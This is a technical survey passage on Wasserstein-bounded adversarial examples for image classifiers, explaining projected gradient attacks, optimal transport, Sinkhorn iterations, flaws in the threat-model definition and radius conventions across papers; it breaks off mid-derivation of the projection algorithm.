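# Wasserstein-bounded adversarial examples: threat model, projection algorithms, attacks and defences

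## Background: adversarial examples, projected gradient attacks and optimal transport

A Wasserstein-bounded adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered by moving a limited amount of brightness a limited distance across the picture, so that an image classifier mislabels it. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed this as an alternative to the usual attack, which changes the brightness of each pixel by a small amount. The proposal combines research on adversarial attacks against neural networks, which grew rapidly after 2013, with optimal transport. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a pile of material into a new shape as efficiently as possible, and it dates back to the eighteenth century.

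### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier, usually a neural network, computes a score for each possible label from an image's pixels and returns the label with the highest score. Its input is a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a picture with $n$ pixels gives $n$ numbers; a colour picture has three per pixel. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small on a large collection of labelled pictures. The loss is near zero when the score of the true label $y$ is much higher than the others, and large when another label's score is much higher. Most experiments in this field use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet is a harder test, with much larger photographs.

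Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a good network misclassify a picture by adding a barely visible change, which they computed by maximising the network's error. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different pictures, so the effect did not depend on one particular training run. A standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, pairs a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly with a seemingly identical one that it mislabels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness, though many people had thought it specific to deep networks.

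### Limits on the size of a change

An attack on a classifier is trivial if the attacker can change the image without limit, since they could replace a picture of a panda with one of a cat. Each attack therefore comes with a threat model, a statement of which altered images the attacker may use. The altered image is written $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ lists the change to every pixel. The usual threat models bound some norm of $\delta$, a measure of its overall size, by a radius $\varepsilon$.

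The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the ℓ1 norm is the total change, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. For a four-pixel image with $\delta = (0.1, -0.2, 0, 0.2)$, the three norms are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an ℓ1 limit of suitable size lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. The set of all images within the radius is called a ball around $x$, although for ℓ∞ its shape is a cube.

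Robustness under one norm is a poor predictor of robustness under another. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained an MNIST classifier against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3. Its test accuracy was 90.3% under those attacks, 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2.0 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 10. For this reason *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of classifiers that read ballots, tests six norm attacks instead of relying on ℓ∞ alone.

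None of these norms depends on where a pixel sits, so permuting the entries of $\delta$ leaves each norm unchanged. Moving a stroke of a digit one pixel sideways is therefore a large change under ℓ∞, although a person would barely notice it. The Wasserstein distance does depend on position.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this repeatedly. It steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and, if the step has left the ball, returns to the nearest image inside it. (The name has "descent" in it because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) In the notation of Wong and colleagues,

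$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \arg\max_{\|v\|\le\alpha} v^\top \nabla \ell(x^{(t)}, y)\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss with the parameters held fixed, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)$ is the ball of allowed images. The attack starts at $x$ or at a random point in the ball.

The inner maximisation picks the step $v$, of length at most $\alpha$, that has the largest inner product with the gradient $g$. The solution depends on the norm used to measure length. Under ℓ∞ each pixel can change by up to $\alpha$ independently of the others, so the best step moves every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and $v = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Under ℓ2 the limit applies to all pixels jointly, and the best step points along the gradient, so $v = \alpha g / \|g\|_2$. Under ℓ1 the best step changes only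 the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

For two pixels with $g = (0.003, -0.004)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the ℓ∞ step is $(0.01, -0.01)$, the ℓ2 step is $(0.006, -0.008)$ and the ℓ1 step is $(0, -0.01)$. A plain gradient step, $\alpha g$, would be $(0.00003, -0.00004)$, which barely changes the pixels, so attacks normalise the gradient. The ℓ1 step changes only one pixel at a time, which is slow, so Maini and colleagues updated between 5 and 20 pixels at once.

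The attacker then projects $w$, the image after the step, onto the ball by finding the point $z$ in the ball that minimises $\|w - z\|_2^2$. For an ℓ∞ ball this takes one line of code. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the limit applies to each pixel separately, so each pixel of $w$ moves independently to the nearest value between $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a pixel has changed by 0.05, the projection reduces its change to 0.03. For an ℓ2 ball the nearest point lies on the straight line from $w$ to the centre, so the attacker multiplies the perturbation $\delta$ by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$.

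The ℓ1 projection already needs a small algorithm, which sorts the changes by size, computes a threshold, subtracts it from the size of every change and sets any size that would become negative to zero. With $\delta = (0.6, -0.5, 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.3 and the result is $(0.3, -0.2, 0)$. No similar formula exists for projecting onto a Wasserstein ball. As Wong and colleagues note, even computing the Wasserstein distance between two images means solving an optimisation problem, and a projection has to search over images as well.

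PGD may not find the worst image in the ball, because the loss is not a concave function of the pixels and the ascent can stop at a local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of several images. It reached many different local maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Later practice has been more cautious, and the standard test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robustness. A classifier's accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy against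 the worst allowed image, since a stronger attack could lower it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises it on pictures after an attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with one optimisation inside another,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

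where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. An earlier method, the fast gradient sign method, makes do with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along $\mathrm{sign}(g)$.

In practice training is a loop:

1. Take the next labelled pictures from the training set.
2. Run PGD on each of them against the network in its current state.
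3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ on the attacked pictures, and update $\theta$ as in ordinary training.

In principle, a projected gradient attack can use any constraint set with a workable projection, but the computing time depends on how hard that projection is. Maini and colleagues used 40 steps for their ℓ∞ attack when training on CIFAR-10, which adds 40 gradient computations and 40 projections per image in every epoch. Projection by clipping takes negligible time, but a projection that needs its own iterative algorithm can be slow enough to make training infeasible.

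Adversarial training has held up well against ℓp attacks. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the RobustBench results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The most robust model has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The average model has 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on clean images. Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, though, because the PGD attack used in training may miss the worst image.

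### Optimal transport as a linear program

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) explains the problem using warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds $x_i$ units of raw material, factory $j$ needs $z_j$ units, and a haulier charges $C_{ij}$ to carry one unit from $i$ to $j$. Total supply equals total demand. The problem is to find the cheapest way to ship everything.

For images, both the warehouses and the factories are pixel positions, and the material is pixel mass, meaning brightness that one can move. The image $x$ gives the mass at the start and $z$ the mass at the end. The cost matrix $C$ holds the price of moving one unit of mass between each pair of pixels, usually their distance. The unknown is the transport plan $\Pi$, a table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The problem is

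$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The row constraints ensure that $\Pi$ transports all the mass of $x$, counting mass that stays in place as moved at zero cost. The column constraints ensure that the transported mass forms $z$. The objective and constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, and its minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two images.

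A two-pixel image shows the mechanics. Let $x = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $z = (0.4, 0.6)$, and let a move from one pixel to the other cost 1 per unit. The left pixel has 0.3 too much and the right pixel 0.3 too little, so the best plan leaves 0.4 on the left and 0.3 on the right where they are and carries 0.3 across:

$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{cost} = 0.3.$$

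With $n$ pixels, the transport plan has $n^2$ unknowns. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 unknowns. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) gives the worst-case running time of exact solvers for general cost matrices as order $n^3 \log n$, and notes that computing a single distance could take more than a few seconds once $n$ reached a few hundred. PGD would have to solve a harder problem than this at every step, for every image.

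### Lagrange multipliers and dual problems

The fast algorithms all get round the size of the plan in the same way: they search over prices for the constraints instead of over the plan itself. Suppose the task is to make $\tfrac12(t-3)^2$ as small as possible while keeping $t \le 1$. The answer is plainly $t = 1$, with value 2. The method of Lagrange multipliers gets there by dropping the limit and charging for breaking it, at a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit:

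$$\tfrac12 (t-3)^2 + \lambda (t - 1).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the penalised objective is smallest at $t = 3 - \lambda$. Substituting this gives the dual function $g(\lambda) = 2\lambda - \tfrac12\lambda^2$. The penalty is zero or negative for any $t$ within the limit, so $g(\lambda)$ never exceeds the true minimum. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that maximises this lower bound. Here that is $\lambda = 2$, which gives the correct minimum, $g = 2$, and the correct solution, $t = 1$. For convex problems such as those in this field, the dual maximum equals the true minimum under mild conditions.

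The slope of the dual function is $g'(\lambda) = 2 - \lambda = t - 1$, the amount by which the best response $t$ exceeds the limit of 1. The slope is positive when the multiplier $\lambda$ is too low and negative when it is too high, so its sign is enough to guide a search for the right $\lambda$. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) uses this fact with a single multiplier on the transport cost, which replaces a search over $n^2$ unknowns with a search over one.

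### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iteration

Exact optimal plans are sparse. There is always an optimal one with at most $2n-1$ non-zero entries, so each pixel sends its mass to very few places. Cuturi's idea was to add a term that favours spread-out plans:

$$\min_{\Pi} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}(\log \Pi_{ij} - 1),$$

with the same row and column constraints. The added sum is minus the entropy of the plan, and it is smaller when mass spreads over more entries. The constant $\gamma$ sets its weight. As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero the solution approaches an exact optimal plan. As $\gamma$ grows it approaches the plan $\Pi_{ij} = x_i z_j$, which ignores distance altogether (the images here have total mass 1) and would cost 0.54 in the two-pixel example.

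The benefit shows up once each row constraint gets a multiplier $f_i$ and each column constraint a multiplier $g_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero gives $C_{ij} + \gamma \log \Pi_{ij} - f_i - g_j = 0$, and therefore

$$\Pi_{ij} = u_i\, K_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma}, \quad u_i = e^{f_i/\gamma}, \quad v_j = e^{g_j/\gamma}.$$

So the solution is a known table $K$ with each row and each column multiplied by an unknown number, which leaves only $2n$ unknowns. The Sinkhorn iteration first rescales each row to have the required sum, which makes the column sums wrong. It then rescales each column to have the required sum, which makes the row sums wrong again, but by less than before, and repeats both steps. Each step solves the dual problem exactly for one set of dual variables while the other set stays fixed.

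In the two-pixel example, setting $\gamma = 1.44$ makes the off-diagonal entries of $K$ equal to 0.5. The target row sums are 0.7 and 0.3, and the target column sums are 0.4 and 0.6.

| Step | Plan, row 1 | Plan, row 2 | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($K$) | 1.000, 0.500 | 0.500, 1.000 | 1.500, 1.500 | 1.500, 1.500 |
| Round 1, rows | 0.467, 0.233 | 0.100, 0.200 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.567, 0.433 |
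| Round 1, columns | 0.329, 0.323 | 0.071, 0.277 | 0.652, 0.348 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| Round 2, rows | 0.353, 0.347 | 0.061, 0.239 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.414, 0.586 |
| Round 2, columns | 0.341, 0.355 | 0.059, 0.245 | 0.696, 0.304 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| Limit | 0.342, 0.358 | 0.058, 0.242 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |

The top row sums to 1.5 instead of its target of 0.7, so the first half-round multiplies both its entries by 0.7/1.5. After two rounds, every sum is within 0.004 of its target.

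The limit has a transport cost of 0.416, compared with 0.3 for the optimal plan, because the entropy term causes 0.058 of the mass to move from right to left while 0.358 moves from left to right. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces this excess cost but slows convergence. With $\gamma = 0.43$, the limit has a cost of 0.308, but after two rounds the first row still sums to 0.606 instead of 0.7. If $\gamma$ is very small, $e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma}$ becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

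Each half-round is one matrix-vector multiplication, which suits graphics processors. Cuturi found the method several orders of magnitude faster than exact solvers. On pairs of MNIST digits, his distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even for small $\gamma$, but a classifier built on them beat one built on exact distances. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (Altschuler et al., 2017) later proved that the method approximates the exact cost in time nearly proportional to the $n^2$ entries of the table. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on computation that Peyré and Cuturi report by eight. The method remains central to the field, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives entropic regularisation two chapters.

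The iteration needs both images in advance, because $x$ supplies the row sums and $z$ the column sums. An attacker has only $x$ and must find $z$. Wong and colleagues therefore keep the row step, change the column step and add another multiplier for the transport budget.

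## The threat model: limiting how far pixel mass may move

The threat model lets the attacker replace an image $x$ with any image $z$ whose Wasserstein distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the transport budget. These images form the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. Wong and colleagues' 2019 definition had a gap, which another group closed a year later. Papers also measure $\varepsilon$ in different units, so the same number can allow very different amounts of movement.

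### What the ball contains

The linear program for the Wasserstein distance has a solution only if both images hold the same total mass. Two photographs rarely do, so Wong and colleagues first divide each image by the sum of its pixel values, $\|x\|_1$, which gives every image a mass of 1:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon) = \Big\{ z \;:\; W\Big(\frac{x}{\|x\|_1}, \frac{z}{\|z\|_1}\Big) \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

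The transport cost of moving one unit of mass is the straight-line distance between the two pixel positions. This is 1 for a step to the next pixel, 1.41 for a diagonal step, and 2.24 for a move of two columns and one row. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, as Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) explain in *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*, the notes to their released code. The attacker could instead move 5% of the mass by two pixels, or 1% by ten.

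In a colour image, mass moves only within its own channel, so red brightness can move to another pixel but cannot become blue brightness. This keeps the problem two-dimensional and prevents the attacker from changing the image's average colour.

The exponent $p$ in the $p$-Wasserstein distance determines how heavily long moves are penalised, because the cost of a move is the pixel distance raised to the power $p$. With $p=1$, carrying one unit two pixels costs the same as carrying two units one pixel. With $p=2$, the first costs 4 and the second costs 2, so the lowest-cost plans consist of many short moves. The main experiments of Wong and colleagues use $p=1$, but the function that builds the cost matrix in their package defaults to $p=2$, so anyone who calls it without setting $p$ gets a different ball. Some definitions also take the $p$-th root of the total cost, while the projection problem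 limits the total itself. The two agree for $p=1$, but for $p=2$ a limit of 0.01 on the total is a radius of 0.1 after the root.

The ball is convex when all the images in it have the same mass as $x$, so the average of any two allowed images is also allowed. Take a plan that turns $x$ into $z_1$ and another that turns $x$ into $z_2$, both within budget. The average of the two plans turns $x$ into the average of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its transport cost is the average of the two costs, so it is also within budget. Because the ball is convex, the projection step has a single answer that an algorithm can reliably find.

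### Six pixels

Wong and colleagues compare the Wasserstein distance with the ℓ∞ distance using a row of six pixels, $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, whose left half is white and right half black. Shifting the row one place to the right gives $(0,1,1,1,0,0)$. Each of the three units of mass moves one pixel, so the transport cost is 3, or 1 per unit of mass. Two pixels change by the full range between black and white, so the ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible.

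If all six pixels instead turn mid-grey (0.5), no pixel changes by more than 0.5, but half the mass has to reach the right half of the row. Each white pixel can send 0.5 three places to the right, for a total transport cost of 4.5, or 1.5 per unit of mass. This is the minimum, because the least cost in a row of pixels is the sum of the net amounts that have to cross each boundary between neighbours, here 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. So the greying is a smaller change than the shift under ℓ∞ but a larger one under the Wasserstein distance.

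| Changed image | Wasserstein, per unit of mass | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted one place, $(0,1,1,1,0,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Shifted three places, $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$ | 3 | 1 | 2.45 | 6 |
| All pixels 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 3 |

The ℓ2 norm ranks the one-place shift and the greying in the same order as ℓ∞, but ℓ1 agrees with the Wasserstein distance. Like the other norms, though, ℓ1 ignores how far apart pixels are. If a single white pixel on a black row moves five places instead of one, the ℓ1 change is still 2, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 5.

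Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured the same effect on MNIST digits in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. When they shifted the images by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width, the average Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2. The ℓ2 distance only about doubled, from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3, because it nearly stops growing once the shifted strokes no longer overlap the old ones.

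### What a radius buys

Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the mass of the image gives the budget in units of brightness, $\delta = \varepsilon \|x\|_1$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. If their mean is 0.5, the mass is 1,536, and a radius of 0.005, the largest in the main CIFAR-10 tests of Wu and colleagues, allows 7.68 units of brightness to move one pixel.

The attacker could use those 7.68 units to empty 15 mid-grey values into their neighbours, which turns 15 values black and 15 white, or to change many more values slightly. Moving one unit of pixel mass uses at least 1 unit of the budget and adds at most 2 to the sum of absolute changes, so every image in this ball lies within an ℓ1 distance of 15.36 of the original. Averaged over the photograph, that is at most 0.005 per value, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attack, with radius 8/255, may change every value by 0.031.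 The Wasserstein attacker can change the image much less in total but can concentrate the change in a few values.

Because the budget is a share of the image's mass, dark images get a smaller one. A photograph with a mean brightness of 0.1 gets 1.54 units at the same radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a white digit on black with a mass of 100 gets 10 units, while its photographic negative, with a mass of 684, gets 68, though both are equally easy to read. An ℓ∞ ball allows the same per-pixel change in an image and its negative.

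Wong and colleagues give rotations and translations as examples of changes that are small in Wasserstein distance. Shifting a whole image by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 1 per unit of mass, provided nothing falls off the edge, because the centre of mass moves one pixel and no transport plan can achieve that with less movement. A CIFAR-10 radius of 0.005 is therefore 200 times too small to contain a one-pixel shift. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.8 for rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph by 5°, and the same for a three-pixel Gaussian blur. The radii used on MNIST are larger. Wu and colleagues go up to 0.5, and the headline result of Wong and colleagues uses 1.0, which is just enough for a one-pixel shift. A shift is thus a modest change in Wasserstein distance, but most of the balls used in experiments are too small to contain even a one-pixel shift, and Hu and colleagues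 found that training on attacks from the ball rarely helped against real shifts and rotations.

### The dimming attack and the corrected definition

Normalising an image removes its overall brightness, so if an attacker divides every pixel by 30, the factor cancels in the definition above. The row $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and its dimmed version both normalise to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0)$, so the distance between them is 0.

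Hu and colleagues used this against the MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. Without gradients or search, they made it misclassify 86% of the test images by dividing every pixel value by 30. Each dimmed image was at distance 0 from its original and so lay inside a ball of any radius.

This is a serious fault in the definition, but it is weaker evidence about the classifier. A white pixel divided by 30 has a value of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is nearly black, so a person would struggle with many of these digits too. The attack of Wong and colleagues never produces such images because, as Hu and colleagues point out, it multiplies its normalised result by the mass of the original. The algorithm therefore always required equal mass, and only the written threat model omitted this condition. A classifier could also undo the scaling by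 normalising its own input.

The corrected ball states the missing condition and adds another:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon) = \big\{ z \;:\; W_p(x,z) \le \varepsilon,\;\; \|z\|_1 = \|x\|_1,\;\; 0 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i \big\}.$$

$W_p(x,z)$ is still the distance between normalised images. The equal-mass condition excludes dimming, and the last condition excludes images with pixel values that a screen cannot display. If two neighbouring pixels have values 0.8 and 0.7, a transport plan may carry 0.5 from the first to the second, which raises the second to 1.2. Clipping that pixel to 1 removes mass and can push the image out of the ball. Wu and colleagues impose the same conditions without normalising. They define the distance only between images of equal mass and require the attacked image to have values between 0 and 1.

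The correction excludes any change in overall brightness, including dimming, from the ball at every radius, whereas an ℓ∞ ball admits at least slight changes. Any camera produces such changes when the exposure changes.

Colour leaves a smaller gap of the same kind. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately and add up the three distances:

$$W_p(x,z) = \sum_{i \in \{R,G,B\}} W_p\Big(\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|_1}, \frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|_1}\Big).$$

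Suppose each channel holds 300 units, and an attacker scales the red channel up to 400 and the blue channel down to 200. The pattern within each channel is unchanged, so all three distances are 0, and the total is still 900. As long as no red value exceeds 1, a literal reading of the formula places the new picture, with its orange cast, inside every ball. Hu and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since they allow mass to move only within a channel. Requiring each channel to keep its own mass rules this out. The code of Wu and colleagues meets that requirement because *wasserstein_attack.py* builds a separate transport plan for each channel from the raw pixel values, and a transport plan neither creates nor destroys mass.

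### Three ways of writing the radius

Wong et al. and Wu et al. define $\varepsilon$ per unit of mass, so 0.005 lets 0.5% of the mass move one pixel. Hu et al. report $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the number of pixels $n$, with values from 5 to 1,600. Since the mass is $n$ times the mean brightness, multiplying their figure by the mean brightness gives the budget in brightness units, at least for a greyscale image.

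For colour images, the conversion depends on what $n$ counts. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions and 3,072 values, and the paper does not specify which it uses. The released code suggests 3,072. The attack script, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, starts at a radius of 0.001 and allows 400 steps by default. The accompanying notes (Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020, *improved_wasserstein*) show a radius of 0.005 at step 5, so the search ends near 0.4. In the paper's comparison with the attack of Wong and colleagues, the largest CIFAR-10 radius is 1,000, which equals 0.33 if $n$ is 3,072 and 0.98 if $n$ is 1,024. Only 0.33 is within the script's default range. This is not conclusive, because a separate test of step sizes uses radii up to 1,600, which equals 0.52 or 1.56, and both are outside that range.

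A sample progress line in the same notes fits this reading, with 59.8% of images still correctly classified at a radius of 0.005. That radius is about 15 on the 3,072 scale, and the paper reports 68% accuracy at 10 and 58% at 20. On the 1,024 scale it is about 5, where the paper reports 76%. The line doesn't include the model's name, so it is only supporting evidence.

The sum over channels adds a further factor of three. In the mid-grey photograph each channel holds 512 units, so moving 7.68 units by one pixel gives a distance of $7.68/512 = 0.015$ under the printed formula and 0.005 under the convention of Wu and colleagues. An implementation that normalised the whole photograph at once would also give 0.005. A CIFAR-10 radius from one of these papers can therefore be converted to the other's convention only to within a factor of three.

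| Source | What the radius counts | Radius needed to move 7.68 units one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Cost per unit of mass | 0.005 |
| Wu and colleagues | Cost per unit of mass | 0.005 |
| Hu and colleagues | Sum of the channel distances, times $n$ | 46 by the printed formula, 15 if the whole photograph is normalised at once ($n = 3{,}072$) |

### Rotations, flow fields and colour shifts

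Other researchers had already defined attacks without ℓp norms by limiting the attacker to recognisable transformations. Engstrom and others fooled deep networks with geometric transformations such as rotations. Such an attacker chooses only a few numbers, for instance an angle and two offsets, and a tilted camera might have taken any of the resulting images.

The Wasserstein ball is much broader than a set of rotated images. It is convex, while a set of rotated images is not. For example, averaging a digit turned 10° clockwise with the same digit turned 10° anticlockwise produces two overlaid digits rather than a rotated one. Hu and colleagues place these threat models on a spectrum. At the narrow end, a developer can defend well by adding rotated or shifted copies to the training data, but has to know in advance which transformation to expect. A Wasserstein ball does not require this knowledge,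 but is harder to defend against.

A flow-field attack lies in between. It gives every pixel of the new image its own small displacement and reads the brightness from the displaced position in the old image. This resembles transport, but a flow field copies brightness, whereas a transport plan moves it. Two new pixels can both read from the same bright old pixel and so increase the total mass, which no transport plan allows. Conversely, a plan can split one pixel's mass among several destinations in any proportions.

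Functional attacks, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, apply one function to the colour of every pixel, for example to make the whole picture slightly warmer. They change the amount of each colour, which the Wasserstein ball holds fixed, and leave shapes where they are. Robustness to functional attacks gives little reason to expect robustness to Wasserstein attacks, or vice versa.

### A ball around the data instead of the image

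A separate line of research uses the Wasserstein distance to surround a distribution of data. Wong and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Sinha and colleagues (2018), who take this approach, known as distributionally robust optimisation. With $P$ as the distribution of the training data and $\rho$ as the radius, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q \,:\, W(P,Q) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

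The optimal transport mathematics is the same as before, but it now moves probability between whole images instead of mass between pixels. The cost of a move is the distance between the two images, usually measured by an ordinary norm. The adversary's budget limits the average change over the data, so with 100 images and a budget of 0.1, it may alter ten images by a distance of 1 and leave the other ninety unchanged. In the threat model of Wong and colleagues, each image has its own budget, and any unused part can't be transferred to another image.

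The distributional version does not require changes within an image to come from moving brightness. With an ℓ2 cost between images, the adversary can add and subtract brightness freely, as in ordinary adversarial training. A growing literature connects this framework to standard adversarial training, so a paper with both "Wasserstein" and "adversarial" in its title may not be about moving pixel mass. Results from one setting apply to the other only where someone has proved a connection.

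### Variants of the image ball

The image ball itself has changed little since 2020. Later attacks still take a gradient step and project the result into a ball around a single image, and most of the new ideas concern the solver. The more substantial proposals for changing the ball came from Hu and colleagues, who noticed that shifts, rotations and blurs move mass smoothly, with neighbouring pixels travelling in similar directions, while a Wasserstein attack can send neighbours opposite ways. They suggested limiting the variance of the movement:

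$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, \|r_j - r_i\|^2 \;-\; \Big\| \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,(r_j - r_i) \Big\|^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ and the plan has a total mass of 1. For the six-pixel row, shifting every pixel one place has a variance of 0. Greying the row has a variance of at least 0.92, because some mass stays put while some travels as far as three places. A limit on this quantity would keep shifts and exclude much of the scattered movement that makes the ball so permissive.

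This limit is not convex, so projection algorithms that rely on convexity no longer apply. A plan that shifts everything one place left has variance 0, and so does a plan that shifts everything one place right, but the average of the two sends half the mass each way and has variance 1. Hu and colleagues also proposed a cruder remedy, blurring the gradient before each attack step so that the attack favours broad changes over isolated pixels. This changes the attacker's search but not the set of allowed images. They tested neither idea.

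No version of the Wasserstein ball guarantees that a perturbed image keeps its true label. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wu (2020) notes that some images in his comparison of ℓ∞-, ℓ2- and Wasserstein-bounded attacks seem to have changed their meaning, and that a large enough budget will do this under any threat model. One proposed definition of an adversarial example excludes images that also change the output of an ideal classifier. Nobody has such a classifier, so experimenters keep the radius small and inspect the images.

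## Projecting onto the Wasserstein ball with Sinkhorn iterations

After a gradient step, the attacker's image $w$ usually lies outside the Wasserstein ball, and PGD needs the nearest image inside it. Wong and colleagues made this step computationally practical with projected Sinkhorn, a version of the Sinkhorn iteration that finds the target image during the iterations and keeps the transport cost within the budget.

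### The exact projection

Divide $x$ and $w$ by the mass of $x$, so that $x$ has a mass of 1. The projection is then

$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_j (w_j-z_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker only wants $z$, but the problem also includes the plan $\Pi$ because it shows that $z$ lies in the ball. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program whose unknowns are the $n^2$ entries of the plan and the $n$ pixels of the image. Wu notes that general-purpose solvers require too much computation at this scale, especially since PGD needs a projection at every step.

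Let $x=(0.8,0.2)$ be a two-pixel image and $w=(0.5,0.5)$ the point to project, with a transport cost of 1 per unit of mass moved between the pixels and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$. Reaching $w$ would require moving 0.3 units, three times the budget. The projection moves 0.1 units instead, giving $z=(0.7,0.3)$, with each pixel 0.2 away from its value in $w$.

### Adding the entropy term

The squared distance depends on the plan only through its column sums, so very different plans can tie. Carrying 0.1 to the right gives the same image as carrying 0.11 to the right and 0.01 back to the left. This is awkward for a dual method, because the multipliers alone don't determine a plan. Wong and colleagues removed the ties by adding the entropy term from Cuturi's method:

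$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_j (w_j-z_j)^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij},$$

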